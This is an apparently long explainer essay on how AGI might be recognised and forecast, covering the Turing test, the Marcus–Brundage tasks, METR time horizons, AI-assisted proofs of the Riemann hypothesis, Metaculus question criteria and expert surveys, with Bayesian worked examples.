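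Translation was an early candidate for such a test. In 1960 the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel considered a story in which a boy finds his toy box and "the box was in the pen". Readers know that "pen" means a playpen here because a toy box wouldn't fit in a writing pen. Bar-Hillel concluded that a good translating machine would need an encyclopedia's worth of knowledge about the world, and he thought it was hopeless to try to give a machine that much. Language models now translate well and have a great deal of such knowledge, so he seems to have been right about what translation requires. But a machine could meet that requirement and still lack many other human abilities, such as remembering yesterday's conversation.

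Chess is the standard example of a single test that was expected to show general intelligence. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. Douglas Hofstadter guessed in 1979 that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might sometimes prefer to talk about poetry. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but it couldn't talk about poetry or anything else. According to Quanta Magazine's *Can Computers Be Mathematicians?* (2022), it evaluated 200 million positions a second, using a huge store of chess knowledge that its programmers had built in.

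### How far a result should change a probability

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a new system is an AGI, and the system then passes a test that an AGI would pass 90% of the time. Whether they should now think the system is probably an AGI depends on how often systems that are not AGIs pass the same test.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 systems are AGIs, and 180 of those AGIs pass a test. If 60% of the other 800 systems also pass, AGIs make up 180 of the 660 that pass, so a pass raises the probability that a system is an AGI from 20% to 27%. If only 5% of the others pass, AGIs make up 180 of the 220 that pass, and the probability rises to 82%.

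| Chance that an AGI passes | Chance that another system passes | Probability of AGI after a pass | Probability of AGI after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 27% | 6% |
| 90% | 5% | 82% | 3% |

Passing the first test is weak evidence that a system has general intelligence, but failing it is fairly strong evidence that the system doesn't. Passing is therefore closer to a necessary condition for general intelligence than to a sufficient one.

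The calculation doesn't include how hard people find the test. Multiplying two twenty-digit numbers is very hard for people, but a pocket-sized machine can do it. A milestone's author can also overlook an easy way to reach it. In 1984 a publisher brought out a book by a program called Racter, which interested readers mainly because a computer had written it. Anyone who had named "the first published book by an AI" as a sign of AGI would have had to count Racter's book as one.

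The chance that a system without general intelligence passes the test is usually a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. If that chance is 20% in the second row instead of 5%, a pass raises the probability that the system has general intelligence to only 53%. The guess also depends on the definition of AGI, which determines which systems count as having general intelligence.

Several weak tests can add up to strong evidence if they are independent. Passing ten independent tests like the one in the first row would raise the probability from 20% to about 94%. But if all ten measure the same skill, a system that passes one will pass the rest, and the probability rises only to about 27%.

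### Moved goalposts or poor evidence

The "AI effect" is the tendency to stop treating a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler expressed this by defining intelligence as whatever machines haven't done yet.

Some people accuse critics of moving the goalposts by saying that a task requires real understanding, then calling it mere computation once a machine does it. If critics respond this way to every success, no machine could ever persuade them. The objection is also weak by itself, because the human brain presumably works through mechanisms too, and finding one wouldn't show that people are unintelligent.

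Others say the tests were poor evidence all along. Hofstadter's guess implied that a program without general intelligence had almost no chance of becoming world chess champion. Deep Blue's victory showed that this was a mistake, since anyone could see how it won and that it could do nothing else. It made more sense to revise the estimate than to conclude from an earlier prediction that Deep Blue had general intelligence.

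The second reading seems right for chess, but it doesn't excuse every critic. A fair revision needs to be based on a discovery, such as a shortcut or a failure at closely related tasks, and not just on the fact that a computer succeeded. It also helps if critics estimate beforehand how likely a system without general intelligence is to succeed.

Someone who wrongly believed that chess, and then translation, required AGI should be less confident that the next test separates AGI from everything else. Deep Blue, AlphaFold and the early translation programs were separate systems, so a specialised design could explain each success. A language model that does well at translation, programming and law without being rebuilt for each needs a different explanation.

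### The Turing test

Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a judge should exchange typed messages with a person and a machine, then say which is which. This test is arguably AI-complete, because the judge can ask about anything. A machine that could always answer as well as a person would have to be able to do every task that fits into a conversation.

In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California San Diego, ran the test with 284 participants, some students and others recruited online. Each judge talked to a person and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then chose the one they thought was human. Judges would choose a system they couldn't distinguish from a human half the time. Some systems received a "persona" prompt with instructions to act like a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang.

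| System | Chosen as the human, with persona | Without persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56% | 38% |
| ELIZA | Not applicable | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Not tested | 21% |

ELIZA is a program from the 1960s that mostly turns the user's statements into questions. Judges picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human more often than they picked the real people, which is more than passing requires.

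The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score, though the model's knowledge and reasoning were the same in both conditions. The prompt arguably only explained the game to the model, and following such an instruction convincingly is a real ability. But the result is then better evidence of skill at imitation than of the range of problems the model could solve. Five minutes of chat also leaves little time to test memory, long projects or learning, so the argument that conversation is AI-complete doesn't apply to this version of the test.

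GPT-4.5's pass is weak evidence of AGI. The model came out between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which scored 27% and 57% in *A Definition of AGI*, so by that definition a system well short of AGI could pass. Later passes by similar systems add almost no evidence. AGI Society's comparison for GPT-6 Astra cites only "prior GPT evidence" on this test. Failure has also become less informative, since a very capable assistant might fail if its developers trained it to admit to being an AI.

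A test would be much harder to pass without general ability if it lasted several days and expert judges set unfamiliar problems and returned to earlier ones. Such a test would also be closer to the kind Turing's argument depends on.

### The ten Marcus–Brundage tasks

A set of different tasks avoids some of the problems with a single test. Gary Marcus, whose earlier list of five tasks Morris and colleagues criticised, agreed on a list of ten with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, for a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. In shortened form, AI must:

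1. follow a new film and explain its plot, characters and jokes;
2. do much the same for a new novel;
3. write engaging short biographies without inventing facts;
4. learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours;
5. write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases;
6. reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert;
7. write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize;
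8. write screenplays worthy of an Oscar;
9. make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize;
10. convert arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

Tasks 7 to 9 allow little or no human involvement. According to AGI Society, Marcus and Brundage counted success at eight or more tasks as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI.

The evidence is clearest for the tenth task. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude, working largely on its own, had produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Claude wrote 13 million lines of code and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. The task calls for converting "arbitrary proofs", and this is only one, but it is far harder to convert than most.

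Results on tasks 1 to 6 depend more on how strict the judges are. Astra's efficiency at the ARC-AGI-3 games suggests that it could learn many video games, although commercial games are much more complicated. Current models can discuss novels and draft legal briefs, but they would still fail the legal task if they occasionally invented a case. The millions of lines of checked code produced for the tenth task don't show that a model can pass the sixth, because a non-expert's request for an app doesn't specify the result as exactly as a mathematical theorem does.

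The prizewinning books and screenplays look furthest away. In late November the newsletter thezvi still described AI systems as "remarkably bad" at writing, though it also quoted Dan Hendrycks calling Google's Gemini Neon a great writer. The discovery task is harder to judge because the best candidates come from mathematics, which has no Nobel Prize, and a mathematician worked on the most famous one throughout.

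A generous count in November 2026 would therefore give AI seven of the ten tasks, and a strict count perhaps only the last. On the generous count, a discovery that AI made mostly by itself could bring the total to the eight needed.

Eight out of ten is a sensible threshold if the tasks are fairly independent. Suppose a system without general intelligence has a 50% chance of passing each task and an AGI has a 90% chance. The first has only about a 5% chance of passing eight or more, while the AGI has about a 93% chance, so ten tests that are weak individually make a strong test together. In practice, the evidence would be weaker because the tasks are related. A system that can write a fine novel, for example, can probably write a good screenplay. The evidence would be weaker still if one system wrote the books and a different one proved the theorems. AGI Society makes this point about OpenAI's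 results, noting that abilities demonstrated by several systems are not necessarily abilities of GPT-6 Astra.

### Rediscovering general relativity

Demis Hassabis has proposed testing scientific originality by training a system only on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it can come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. By 1911 physicists had special relativity, Einstein's idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, and the mathematics of curved spaces. They also knew that Mercury's orbit shifted slightly more than Newton's theory predicted, by about 43 arcseconds a century.

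The test is appealing because the system couldn't have memorised the answer, but keeping the answer out of the training data would take a lot of work. A scan of a book from 1905 may include a preface from 1950, and a library may have the wrong date for a document. The experimenters also know the answer and may hint at it. Even asking the system to improve the theory of gravity tells it which theory to work on.

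If the system wrote 10,000 theories and a modern physicist found something like general relativity among them, much of the achievement would belong to the physicist, who knew which one to choose. In a better test, the system would pick one theory, explain why it is better than the alternatives, and use it to calculate Mercury's orbit before anyone comments on its theories.

If a system trained only on text from before 1912 failed to find general relativity, that would be weak evidence that it isn't AGI. Nearly every physicist alive in 1911 also failed to find it, and the system would have much less text to learn from than current models do. Suppose a typical AGI has a 10% chance of passing and a system that isn't AGI has a 0.1% chance. If the initial probability that the system is AGI is 20%, a pass would raise it to 96%, but a failure would lower it only to 18%. The test is better suited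 to Legg's full AGI, which includes the rarest human achievements, than to his minimal AGI.

### Time horizons

METR measures how long a task an AI system can complete, rather than whether it passes or fails. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and run AI agents on the same tasks. They then fit a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the time people needed. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%.

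METR's January 2026 table listed about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, though a later correction reduced the values for recent models by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in early 2026, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours.

A system with a 16-hour horizon fails about half of its attempts at tasks that take a person that long, so it can't necessarily replace someone for two working days. The horizon is much shorter at higher success rates. METR originally estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at about an hour for a 50% success rate and 15 minutes for 80%. A project with eight essential parts, each with an independent 50% chance of success, would succeed less than once in 200 attempts.

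METR's tasks also limit what it can measure. In May 2026 it said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current set. If an agent completes 70% of the longest tasks, its 50% horizon must be longer than those tasks, but METR can't tell from the data whether it is 20 hours or 200. To find out, METR needs many tasks that take a skilled person several days or weeks, which are expensive to create and time.

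A longer horizon is good evidence of the kind of autonomy that OpenAI's definition requires, but weaker evidence of generality because the tasks come from a small part of human work. The researcher Richard Ngo's idea of a "t-AGI" combines the two. For example, a system is a one-hour AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have an hour for each task. METR's figures would fit that definition only if its tasks covered a similarly wide range.

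### The mathematics results of autumn 2026

AI systems had settled some old problems earlier in 2026. Smithsonian Magazine mentions an OpenAI model's solution to a problem Paul Erdős posed in 1946, and mathematician Levent Alpöge's disproof of the Jacobian conjecture, obtained with an Anthropic model.

In September OpenAI announced a solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem that includes a smooth outside force. The problem is whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. AGI Society reports that OpenAI attributed the proof to an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and used Astra to formalise and verify it. The effort involved $15 million and 10,000 AI systems, according to Guardian figures in Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery*. Scientific American credits the approach to two people, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.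 In October OpenAI posted hundreds more solutions, which were expected to take some time to confirm, according to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*.

The best-known result came on 20 November, when Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude over about six weeks. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that every point where the zeta function equals zero, apart from the negative even integers, is a complex number whose real part is exactly 1/2. If so, the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be.

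An earlier attempt had failed. According to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), Anthropic employees asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and to believe in itself. Claude coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half and improved a related bound. In August Anthropic described the improvement as an unintended by-product of a request that Claude could not fulfil.

Alpöge's four-page note is the main account of how the November proof came about. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he started from a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's method relies on a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced that technique with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He wrote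 that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end, and that he was not yet an expert in the parts it had worked out.

Anthropic declined to comment, according to the Bloomberg report in Mint's *Claude solved a 150-year-old maths mystery, claims Anthropic researcher*. The announcement came a day after the company's shares began trading, which was a good reason to want outside checks.

### What people have checked

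Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A successful check shows only that the code proves whatever statement it contains, so reviewers also had to make sure that the statement was the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day, after confirming four things:

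- The official statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, is correct. Experts had already examined it.
- The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people tried it and produced the same exported proof.
- Alpöge's theorem is exactly the statement in Mathlib. Two independent tools compared them.
- The exported proof is valid. Several checkers in different programming languages accepted it.

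Using several checkers was important because Lean has had bugs. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrated one that made Lean accept a short, bogus proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one version of the checker is unlikely to be present in versions other people wrote separately. Two of the checkers used on the Riemann proof also come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is sound.

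On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce two shorter versions, of about 300,000 and 76,000 lines. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking the compact version the next day and that his tools found no errors. Andrew Sutherland of MIT also ran successful checks. The shorter versions also cover a generalised form of the hypothesis, whereas the communities' certificate covers only the original.

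The proof therefore seems very likely to be correct, but mathematicians don't yet understand it well. Rubinstein's explanation of its ideas ran to 265 pages in late November and still had gaps. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In December the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not decided whether to award the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the prize's rules dated from "a pre-AI era".

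### What superhuman mathematics shows about breadth

The proof surprised nearly everyone. Some forecasters had expected the hypothesis to remain unproven until 2035, and in October Terence Tao suggested that people and AI might solve it by 2050, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. But a surprising result can be weak evidence of AGI, because it can be unlikely whether or not the system has general intelligence. If an AGI had a 3% chance of proving the hypothesis in 2026 and a system without general intelligence had a 2% chance, the proof would raise the probability that the system is an AGI from 20% to 27%, the same increase as the easy test produced.

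Mathematics also suits AI unusually well. A system can try thousands of arguments, check them with Lean, and discard the ones that fail. Few jobs provide such quick and exact feedback. Inc. Russia notes that physics, chemistry and biology often need real experiments, which AI can't speed up in the same way. A manager who makes a bad hire may not find out for a year, and may never know whether another candidate would have done better.

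Claude's proof is better evidence of general intelligence than Deep Blue's victory was. Anthropic did not build Claude only to prove theorems, and people use models from the same family for programming and office work. The proof also needed a long argument that no one had found before, so it is hard to claim that such systems can only repeat their training data. How much better the evidence is depends partly on whether Anthropic trained the internal version of Claude heavily in mathematics, since that could explain the result without much improvement in anything else.

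Alpöge's part in the work complicates the inference further. He chose a promising approach and found the substitute for Stepanov's technique, which a less expert user couldn't have done. *Claude face à Riemann*, on the French site menow.fr, cautions that the proof doesn't show that the public version of Claude could solve the problem from a single question. The formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem is better evidence of autonomy because Claude worked largely on its own, but it started from a human proof.

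The proof counts for little under definitions based on a range of abilities. *A Definition of AGI* already gave GPT-5 full marks for mathematics, so an otherwise identical system would gain no points by proving the Riemann hypothesis. Proving hundreds more theorems would be good evidence that the first success wasn't a fluke, but it wouldn't add points either, because they mostly test the same ability. The proof matters much more for Legg's full AGI.

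Inc. Russia reports that Legg raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65% amid the November results. If those results were his only reason, he treated them as about 1.9 times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2028 as in one where it doesn't. That ratio is somewhat higher than the easy test's 1.5 and far lower than the hard test's 18.

It would be more informative if the same model succeeded in fields where it can't check its own work so easily. In November the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran presented an 83-page paper on quantising gravity that he had developed with GPT-6 Astra, but physicists were still debating it. If a model with no special preparation could produce work that specialists accepted in physics, history and law, mathematical training could no longer plausibly explain its success, and a system without general intelligence would be much less likely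 to do the same.

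## Definitions written for forecasts

The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, made nine predictions in October 2026 for the following twelve months. The last was just "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the report doesn't define AGI, so nobody will be able to show whether the prediction came true. This is odd because Benaich grades his own predictions fairly strictly. A prediction with several conditions has to meet all of them to count as right, and he counted two of the previous year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

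A forecast needs a definition that a judge can apply, so that people who disagree about the forecast will have to accept the judge's answer. Forecasters call deciding the answer "resolving" the question. The questions that are easiest to resolve may not be very informative, however. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, once asked whether OpenAI would claim that GPT-5 was AGI within 30 days of releasing it. OpenAI made no such claim, but that is almost no evidence of what GPT-5 could do.

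AGI covers an open-ended range of abilities, but a judge needs a short list, so whoever writes the definition picks a few tasks and hopes that any system that can do them can do much else. Forecasters then have to predict when a system will do those tasks, even if it later turns out that a system can do them without being very general. A definition can also leave the decision to a person. A 2022 forecasting tournament did this by asking when Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed. That may be closer to what people want to know, but forecasters must then predict Bostrom's opinions as well as progress in AI.

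Even a question that looks precise can be awkward to resolve. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a 2025 survey that asked how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The most confident quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and the least confident quarter at 30% or less. Since they were all answering the same question, their disagreement was about AI. The Riemann hypothesis is one of the problems, but Alpöge worked on the proof with Claude throughout, so a judge would have to decide how much human help is allowed for AI to count as having solved it.

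### The two Metaculus questions

A Metaculus date for AGI may come from either of two questions. The older one, from 2020, is now about the first "weakly general AI system". It used to be called *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, so an old headline about AGI may refer to this easier question. The other is about the "first general AI system". Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* has a copy of its criteria from March 2026.

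| Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|
| Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges try hard to expose the machine, using text, images and audio |
| Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge | Average at least 90% on a large set of exam-style questions by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues |
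| Reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of an SAT from about 2015–2020, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt |
| Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and normal controls, and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours' play | Assemble a detailed model car, or something equivalent, from written instructions, with suitable robot hardware |

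The Loebner Prize was an annual contest for chatbots. A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that readers resolve using common sense. For example, in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" refers to the trophy.

The two questions use different human standards. The weak question describes its tasks as easy for a typical college-educated person. This slightly overstates how easy they are, since three-quarters of the students who take the SAT score below the required percentile. The general question requires only that some people can do each task.

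Both questions require a single unified system to meet all four criteria. For the weak question, this means the system should be able to explain its answer to an SAT problem, or describe its progress and name objects while it plays the game. The requirement rules out a bundle of unrelated programs, such as a chatbot, an exam solver and a game player. It still allows one model trained specifically on all four tasks, although such a model might do very badly at a fifth.

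Requiring all four criteria also makes the forecast date later. If a system has an 80% chance of meeting each criterion by a certain year, and the criteria are independent, it has only a 41% chance of meeting all of them. If the criteria are correlated, the effect is smaller, but adding a task can still make AGI look further away, even if the task has little to do with intelligence.

A public demonstration or a "confident credible statement" from the developers can resolve the weak question. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts vote on it. Accepting a developer's statement is practical, because a company may never bother to publish a run of *Montezuma's Revenge*. But a company has an interest in saying that its system qualifies, so the result depends heavily on how strictly the judges interpret "credible". Manifold, a site where people bet on questions with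 play money, has a version of the general question with similar rules.

In late October 2026, the Metaculus community's median forecast for weakly general AI was 3 September 2027, and the middle half of the forecast ran from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029. The median for the first general AI system was 8 November 2030, and the middle half ran from March 2028 to October 2036. About 1,800 people had answered the first question and about 1,900 the second.

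Part of the forecast for weakly general AI therefore covered dates that had already passed. This can be reasonable, because the resolution date is the day developers first publicly described the successful system. If judges decided in 2027 that GPT-6 Astra had met the criteria, they could backdate the answer to 2026. Some forecasters may also have left old predictions on the site.

A third Metaculus forecast is hard to reconcile with these two. Its median puts the first superintelligence about 28 months after weak AGI. Adding that to the median date for weak AGI gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for the first general AI system. Medians from separate questions don't have to add up, and only 357 people answered this one, but the mismatch is a good reason not to read the dates as stages in a single agreed timeline.

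### Which criteria current systems meet

Current models probably meet the Winograd criterion, since GPT-4 already scored within a few points of 90% in 2023. They also seem good enough at maths for the SAT, since *A Definition of AGI* gives GPT-5 full marks in mathematics.

The weak question's limit on training data can no longer be tested as written, at least for the leading models. Developers train them on huge amounts of text from the web, which very probably includes more than ten SAT exams, and outsiders can't inspect the data. A strict judge would therefore have to fail a model even if it scored 100%. It might be more sensible to use newly written problems of the same difficulty, but that would be a different test.

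The Turing test requirement has a similar problem, because the Loebner contest stopped after 2019. The wording allows another test "of the type", but Metaculus' administrators have said they expect the judges to be reasonably well informed and to try to catch the machine. GPT-4.5's success in Jones and Bergen's five-minute chats is therefore probably not enough.

*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the prize is the hardest of the four weak criteria because it is the only adversarial one. A judge can notice a weakness and keep asking about it, whereas the Atari game never changes. That seems right as a comparison of the tests, but the game may still be what delays resolution. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that a general model might learn *Montezuma's Revenge* well within 100 hours, but there doesn't appear to be a published demonstration by a current general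 model. A successful run would be hard to interpret if the model's training data included a guide to all 24 rooms.

On the general question, leading models have scored above 90% on the Hendrycks questions since 2024. The programming criterion also looks achievable, but errors in the benchmark could make the required 90% impossible to reach. If faulty checks rejected correct programs on 12% of the problems, a perfect programmer would score only 88%.

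The two-hour Turing test and the model car remain. One demonstration of each is enough, which is lenient, but two hours of determined questioning that includes images and sound is a much harder test than five minutes of typing. The model car is the only criterion in either question that requires physical skill.

Some people would not accept that a system was AGI even if it met all four criteria. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, bettors gave a 76% chance that the market's creator would not consider the system that resolves the Metaculus question to be AGI. Only seven people had traded, so the figure is weak evidence. The creator's objection is stronger than the figure, because a rigid model that could never develop a new ability might still meet the criteria.

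### The same future, 69 years apart

AI Impacts has asked AI researchers to forecast two milestones. The better known is high-level machine intelligence, reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The other is "full automation of labour", reached when the same is true of every occupation. Both definitions concern what is feasible, so people might still have jobs after the milestones are reached.

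*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Their combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, but did not reach 50% for full automation of labour until 2116. Yet full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence, because an occupation is either one big task or a collection of smaller ones, and machines that can do every task can do every occupation.

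AI Impacts randomly assigned each respondent to one of the two questions, so a difference between the groups is very unlikely to explain the 69-year gap. An earlier survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), also found a large gap. Its 352 respondents gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within about 45 years, but of full automation only within 122 years.

One likely explanation for the later dates given for occupations is that this version of the question first asked respondents to consider particular jobs, including one that might be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought hard about surgeons or priests may give a later date than someone who has thought about "tasks" in the abstract. Respondents may also have allowed for laws and customs that keep people in work, although the definition excludes these.

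Whatever the reason for the gap, it shows that a researcher's forecast can depend heavily on how the future is described, even when the descriptions amount to nearly the same thing. It doesn't show which date is better. The early date may come from people who forgot about jobs that are hard to automate, or the late one from people who forgot that a very capable machine could learn them.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools the answers about tasks and occupations, and recommends giving two points on the distribution instead of the median. On this analysis, experts think there is a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103. The question about tasks alone gives a 50% chance by 2047. Pooling seems to be a more honest way to show how little we can learn from the survey, though it hides the contradiction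 between the two sets of answers that makes the range so wide.

### A panel of experts and Legg's estimate

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of AI experts and superforecasters in April and May 2026. Superforecasters are people with excellent records at predicting events, mostly in geopolitics. The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in mainly non-physical work. Summaries of the definition differ on how much of that work the AI must cover. Some include every mainly non-physical occupation, while Lee says 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost.

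If AI took 20 years longer to master a few unusual office jobs than the rest, it would meet the 90% version of the definition long before the other version.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median date for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the panel's median probability for that was 80%. Someone who accepted both the 2050 date and the 80% probability would give AGI a 40% chance (half of 80%) of arriving by 2050, so their unconditional median would be later than 2050. News reports of the date tend to leave this out.

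The panellists were also predicting a judgement, that most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The institute has used this method before, and its results are easy to misreport. An item in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally gave 23% as the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030, but the average expert had actually expected 23% of panellists to say that a rapid scenario fitted best. Experts could all expect the panel to split 23 to 77 whatever happens, without any of them believing that rapid progress has a 23% chance. The institute corrected the wording after a critic complained.

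Shane Legg's forecast is for minimal AGI, a lower standard met by a system that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he had put the chance at 50% by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. In September 2026 he was still "comfortable" with 50% and thought it premature to say that AGI had arrived, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. The rise to 65% that Inc. Russia reported therefore came within two and a half months.

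Even "by 2028" is ambiguous. Counting from late November 2026, it could mean 13 months, if minimal AGI has to arrive before 2028 begins, or 25 months, if any time in 2028 will do. A one-year difference matters in a forecast this short, though it would hardly matter in one for 2116.

Under the test Legg has in mind, a system would first have to pass a broad set of typical human tasks. Teams of people with full access to the details of the system would then spend months looking for weak points, and the system would qualify if they found none. This search is useful because, as *How to test for artificial general intelligence* points out, a judge who can invent unseen tasks gets a better sample of a system's abilities than any fixed test set.

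But a judge with that much freedom is harder to predict. If a system failed a task in an odd way, two teams might disagree about whether the task was typical for humans, or one team might search harder for failures than the other. Legg's test seems better than Metaculus' lists for finding out whether a system is general, but worse for producing a result that every forecaster would have to accept.

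### Separating the definition from the people and the date

| What has to happen | Who answered | Date of forecast | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers | AI researchers | 2022 | 2060 |
| The same | AI researchers | 2023 | 2047 |
| Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than workers | AI researchers | 2023 | 2116 |
| AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in mainly non-physical work | Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute panel | April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
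| The same | Superforecasters on the panel | April–May 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 |
| One system meets the four general criteria | Longterm Wiki's copy of the Metaculus forecast | March 2026 | September 2032 |
| The same | Metaculus users | October 2026 | November 2030 |
| One system meets the four weak criteria | Metaculus users | October 2026 | September 2027 |
| AI can do the cognitive tasks that people typically can | Legg | November 2026 | None given; 65% by 2028 |

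AI Impacts' 2023 survey provides the best evidence of how wording affects forecasts, because it drew both groups from the same pool of researchers at the same time. The two Metaculus medians are also good evidence. They come from the same site on the same day, with crowds of similar size, but the dates they forecast are more than three years apart. Most of that gap must reflect the harder criteria, although the two crowds are not identical.

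The date of a survey can matter just as much. AI researchers' median forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, even though the definition stayed the same. The Metaculus median for the general system moved 22 months earlier over about seven months of 2026. In October 2022, the Metaculus medians were 2040 for the general system and 2028 for weakly general AI. The gap has since shrunk from 12 years to about three because the forecast for the general system has moved much more.

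The panel's question about METR's time horizons is more useful than its question about AGI for seeing how forecasts vary with who answers. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. All three groups answered the same question in the same survey, so differences in wording or timing can't explain the nine-year gap between superforecasters and the public.

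Past accuracy may help in choosing between groups of forecasters. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic. This is some reason to expect AGI sooner than the panel does. But 18 months is a short record, and someone who predicts benchmark scores well could still be wrong about when AI will be able to do the last few office jobs.

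*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* adds that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field. Only 21% of the researchers invited to the 2017 paper's survey responded. If those who didn't respond tended to expect slower progress, the published medians were too early, but nobody can estimate the size of that bias from the answers.

Many comparisons mix all three causes. In October 2022, superforecasters gave about a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2030. Less than three months later, Samotsvety, a group of successful forecasters, gave AGI a 31% chance by the same year. The forecasters and the definition were different, and OpenAI had released ChatGPT in between. The two numbers alone are not enough to tell how much of the difference came from each change.

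The 20-year gap between the Metaculus date for a general system and the panel experts' date has the same problem. Timing probably explains only a small part of it, since the Metaculus median moved by less than two years between March and October. The panel's AGI has to beat very good professionals across office work, which seems much harder than the two exams, conversation and model car in the Metaculus definition. The rest of the gap could easily come from differences between the two groups of forecasters, and the only way to find out would be to ask one group about both definitions on the same day.

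Definitions matter more to a forecast when the expected date is close. Ajeya Cotra writes in Planned Obsolescence that if someone expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition "can easily double or triple" their median forecast. She counts AI research as automated when a leading company could fire all its technical staff and slow down by less than 25%, a threshold she calls arbitrary. A stricter threshold might add two years, which would double a two-year forecast but lengthen a 40-year forecast by only 5%.

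The Metaculus medians show an even larger effect. In late October 2026, the median forecast was about ten months away for weakly general AI and about 48 months away for the first general system, nearly five times as long. A company planning for one of these dates would need to know which abilities it was worried about, because a system that can pass an old exam and play an Atari game might not be able to do any of the work in the panel's definition.

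## Whether physical skill is part of general intelligence

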